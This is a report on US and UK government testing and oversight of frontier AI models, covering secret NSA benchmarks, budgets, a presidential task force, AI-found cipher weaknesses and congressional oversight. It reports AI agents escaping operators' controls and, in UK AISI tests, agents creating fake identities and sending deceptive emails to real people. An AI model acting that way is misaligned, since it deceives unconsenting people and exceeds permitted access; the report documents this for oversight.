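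CAISI had also been publishing results, including a 1 May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and an earlier report on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

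Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to two senior White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that foreign governments might steal or tamper with American AI. But he argued that researchers build on published findings, and that CAISI's reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked that CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible".

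In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In November it still had no permanent director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in. The centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

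Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect the staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared political appointees might soften or suppress inconvenient results. Others thought a closer connection to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

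The centre still publishes some guidance. In October it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for dealing with AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that it is contained before agents resume work, and notifying the government. They cover how companies should respond to an incident, but not how particular models behaved, which the missing reports would have described.

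### What Britain published

UK AISI published findings on two leading American models after the American centre's reports had stopped. In the tests where agents invented identities to deceive software developers, the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Fortune.

According to the institute, the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, such as sending deceptive emails from a fake account the agent had just created, and one persistent agent could account for many of them. The figures therefore do not show that Mythos 5 was eight or nine times as likely as the other model to misbehave. The institute also said it did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets.

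The institute also revealed its own mistake, which was to give the models internet access that let them contact people who had not agreed to take part. It has since begun building stronger network controls and live monitoring. If a classified laboratory made the same mistake, the people affected might never learn where the emails came from.

UK AISI relies on companies for access to their models, and a company might give less access if it expected an embarrassing report. But in the same period OpenAI was asking American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so at least one large developer does not seem to see a strong government tester as a threat. The British findings concern how the models behaved, including what they did to real people on the live internet. Publishing them did not reveal flaws in a real government system, whereas revealing such flaws is the main risk in publishing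 the NSA's results.

### Nine billion dollars for chips

The intelligence agencies have asked for far more money for AI than the civilian centre receives. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a May *New York Times* article reprinted in the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, reports that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion. The agencies wanted the money partly for data centres that could run Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need a lot of electricity and liquid cooling. Without those chips, the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks.

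The figure comes from unnamed current and former officials, and Congress had not yet approved the money. The officials said the administration was also moving $800 million from other purposes to buy computing power sooner. White House spokesman Steven Cheung declined to discuss the shortage and complained about leaks and "unverified claims", but did not specifically deny the request. The report is therefore credible evidence that the White House wanted to spend the money, but not that the agencies have received it.

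The $9 billion request is 900 times CAISSI's present annual budget. The comparison is a little unfair, because data centres are a large one-off purchase and the agencies would use them mostly for ordinary intelligence work. The figure is therefore not a measure of what the NSA spends on testing.

The officials also said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to keep using Mythos after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because the model could run on older chips, which offered a way around the chip shortage. A classified contract, then nearly complete, would keep the model away from Americans' data and omit the phrase "any lawful use", which Pete Hegseth had demanded. The White House apparently saw no need for that phrase in intelligence work. Outsiders cannot check how a classified contract defines Americans' data or what happens if an agency breaks the terms.

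### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI. The other leaders he named were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

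The Super Intelligence Force is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI as well as to examine the risks. Under its charter, as the *Wall Street Journal* described it, members must review those risks and how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents. They must also recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. They have 120 days to report, which makes the report due around 1 February 2027 if the count began with Trump's announcement.

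The wording about existing authorities may matter a good deal, because officials had no clear general power in July to make OpenAI switch off a model, and a better plan for using their existing powers would not give them one. The task force is considering a legal duty to report incidents, which would probably need an act of Congress to cover every company.

Putting the intelligence director in charge helps because he can see classified reports about foreign AI, and agencies that might ignore the Commerce Department have to answer him. However, none of the four leaders runs an organisation that mainly tests AI, and two represent the agencies that most want to use it. Clayton told the *Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". This is a reasonable concern for someone in his job, but it gives him a reason to play down dangers that might slow American companies.

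Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, who had earlier called for safeguards on secret uses of AI, criticised the appointments of Clayton and Michael. He told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this pushed aside privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

### The encryption findings of December

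The encryption weaknesses that became public on 2 December are a concrete case for deciding how much to withhold. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics of some ciphers that protect the internet, so they had existed for as long as the ciphers had. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers.

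The companies told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. A US official would not name the companies, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times, but the companies identified themselves.

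The NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of national security systems to move to the new standards faster. It told them to isolate and monitor any system they could not repair immediately. But according to CBS News, a joint statement by the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director described no "immediate and widespread threat". Both assessments may be right, because the danger depends on how long a message has to stay secret. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

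The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this problem as a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years an organisation needs to replace its encryption, and z the years until an attacker can break the old encryption. Some of the data is in danger if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must protect its records for 20 years and needs three years to upgrade. A record that it sends just before finishing the upgrade must stay secret until 23 years from now. If an attacker will be able to break the old cipher 15 years from now, the records the hospital sends today are already at risk. A shop that also needs three years to upgrade, but whose orders are sensitive for only a month, has plenty of time.

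The AI companies' findings may have shortened the time until attackers can break current encryption, though the companies have not said by how much. Publishing the methods could shorten it further by helping attackers, while publishing a warning persuades organisations to upgrade sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward their own upgrades from several years away to the first half of 2027. Upgrading now cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied, which are in danger if they need to stay secret beyond the time when the encryption can be broken.

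This is a good reason to announce the danger while keeping the methods secret. The secrecy harms ordinary users less than usual, because the main remedy is to adopt the new standards, whichever old cipher is weak. An organisation that can upgrade only some of its systems this year would still benefit from knowing which cipher to replace first. Outside experts mentioned one widely used type, 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, as a likely target for quantum computers, but nobody has confirmed that the new findings concern it.

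Withholding a paper is also less effective at containing a discovery when an AI model helped make it, because the model might find the same weakness again for anyone who steals the model or gets past its safeguards. The companies say they have tightened security and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop such attacks. They also accept that other laboratories could make the same discoveries, as the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued that week.

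The companies have not said when they reported the weaknesses, so outsiders cannot tell how long the NSA knew about them before it warned others. In that time it could in principle have used them to read foreign messages. There is no evidence that it did, and the companies say they pressed for speed. Their involvement was a safeguard, because it prevented the NSA from keeping the weaknesses secret as it had with EternalBlue. The NSA could have kept them secret if its own staff had found them using a model on a classified network.

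### An agency that both tests and uses hacking tools

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American ones, and since June it has also assessed the hacking ability of commercial models. Current and former officials told the *New York Times*, whose reporting Defense One summarises, that the agency was experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to measure how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

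An agency in this position has a conflict of interest. Every model above the threshold may come with up to 30 days of early access, so a lower threshold would give the NSA early access to more models. An official who depended on a model might also hesitate to report behaviour that could lead to its withdrawal. A flaw found during a test might be more valuable to the agency's hackers than to the manufacturer. No public evidence shows that such motives have affected a decision, but outsiders could not see it if they had.

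Kosiba's promise that people will always check the models' output addresses a concern about surveillance, but not the question of who would check the director's judgement of where the threshold lies or which flaws to disclose.

There are still good reasons to involve the NSA. Few people outside it know as much about how skilled attackers work, and the June order requires its director to consult officials with other interests. The government could keep that expertise and reduce the conflict by having the NSA write the hardest tests and another agency score them and make the decision. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models so that the public can see and question the agency's work.

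Secrecy for the test itself is easier to defend. Merve Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. She objects that the order gives the public nothing in its place. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Developers' own engineers may not learn how their model performed if they lack security clearances.

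Both supporters and opponents of stricter AI regulation object to the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, wrote on X that a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it, according to Fortune. Adam Thierer of R Street, who generally opposes such rules, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Thierer fears that officials will act arbitrarily, while Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that they will be too lenient. Publishing the framework would let both check for these problems.

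### Who could inspect the tests now

Congress has the strongest legal position. The NSA must keep the intelligence committees informed of its significant activities whether or not the June order mentions them. The agency might argue that testing a commercial product is not an intelligence activity, but the committees also control its budget. In practice, though, the NSA, the Treasury, CISA and the Commerce Department share the work and are overseen by different committees, so no single committee automatically sees the whole process.

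The Senate Intelligence Committee's published questions suggest that its members were thinking mainly about foreign AI that summer. *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* contains written questions from July, after the June order and before Clayton took office. One concerned foreign campaigns against American data centres. Another concerned a bill, which the committee had approved in May, to ensure that Congress received intelligence on how adversaries use advanced AI. Clayton promised to work with the committee on that aim. None of these questions concerned the NSA's benchmark, although members may have asked about it in private.

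Oversight by inspectors general is similarly divided. The NSA and the Treasury, Homeland Security, Commerce and Defense departments each have their own, who can follow the tests only within that agency unless the others help. Five inspectors general investigated STELLARWIND together, but only after Congress ordered it. The dismissals of January 2025 also gave inspectors general a reason to be cautious about a programme that matters to the White House.

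Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 because the armed services had too much interest in passing their own weapons. The office could offer independent advice on whether an AI system works under realistic conditions, but the June order gives it no part in the benchmark, and Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to about 45 in May 2025. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can help little because it oversees only counterterrorism measures and lost its quorum when the president dismissed members in January 2025.

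The Government Accountability Office can audit most federal programmes at Congress's request, so it could still audit the testing even though, as Hickok points out, the order gives it no role. But intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits, so it would probably need firm support from the committees. The Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, could request an audit or issue subpoenas without a new law.

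Members of the public can sue under freedom-of-information law, but they are unlikely to get the benchmark, since judges usually accept an agency's explanation that disclosure would harm national security. They seem to have a better chance of getting the framework, because it is unclassified and agencies subject to the law helped to write it. Officials might try to withhold it as part of their private deliberations, but that exemption does not normally protect a final policy. Officials have also shown the text to several companies, which makes it harder to justify withholding it from others.
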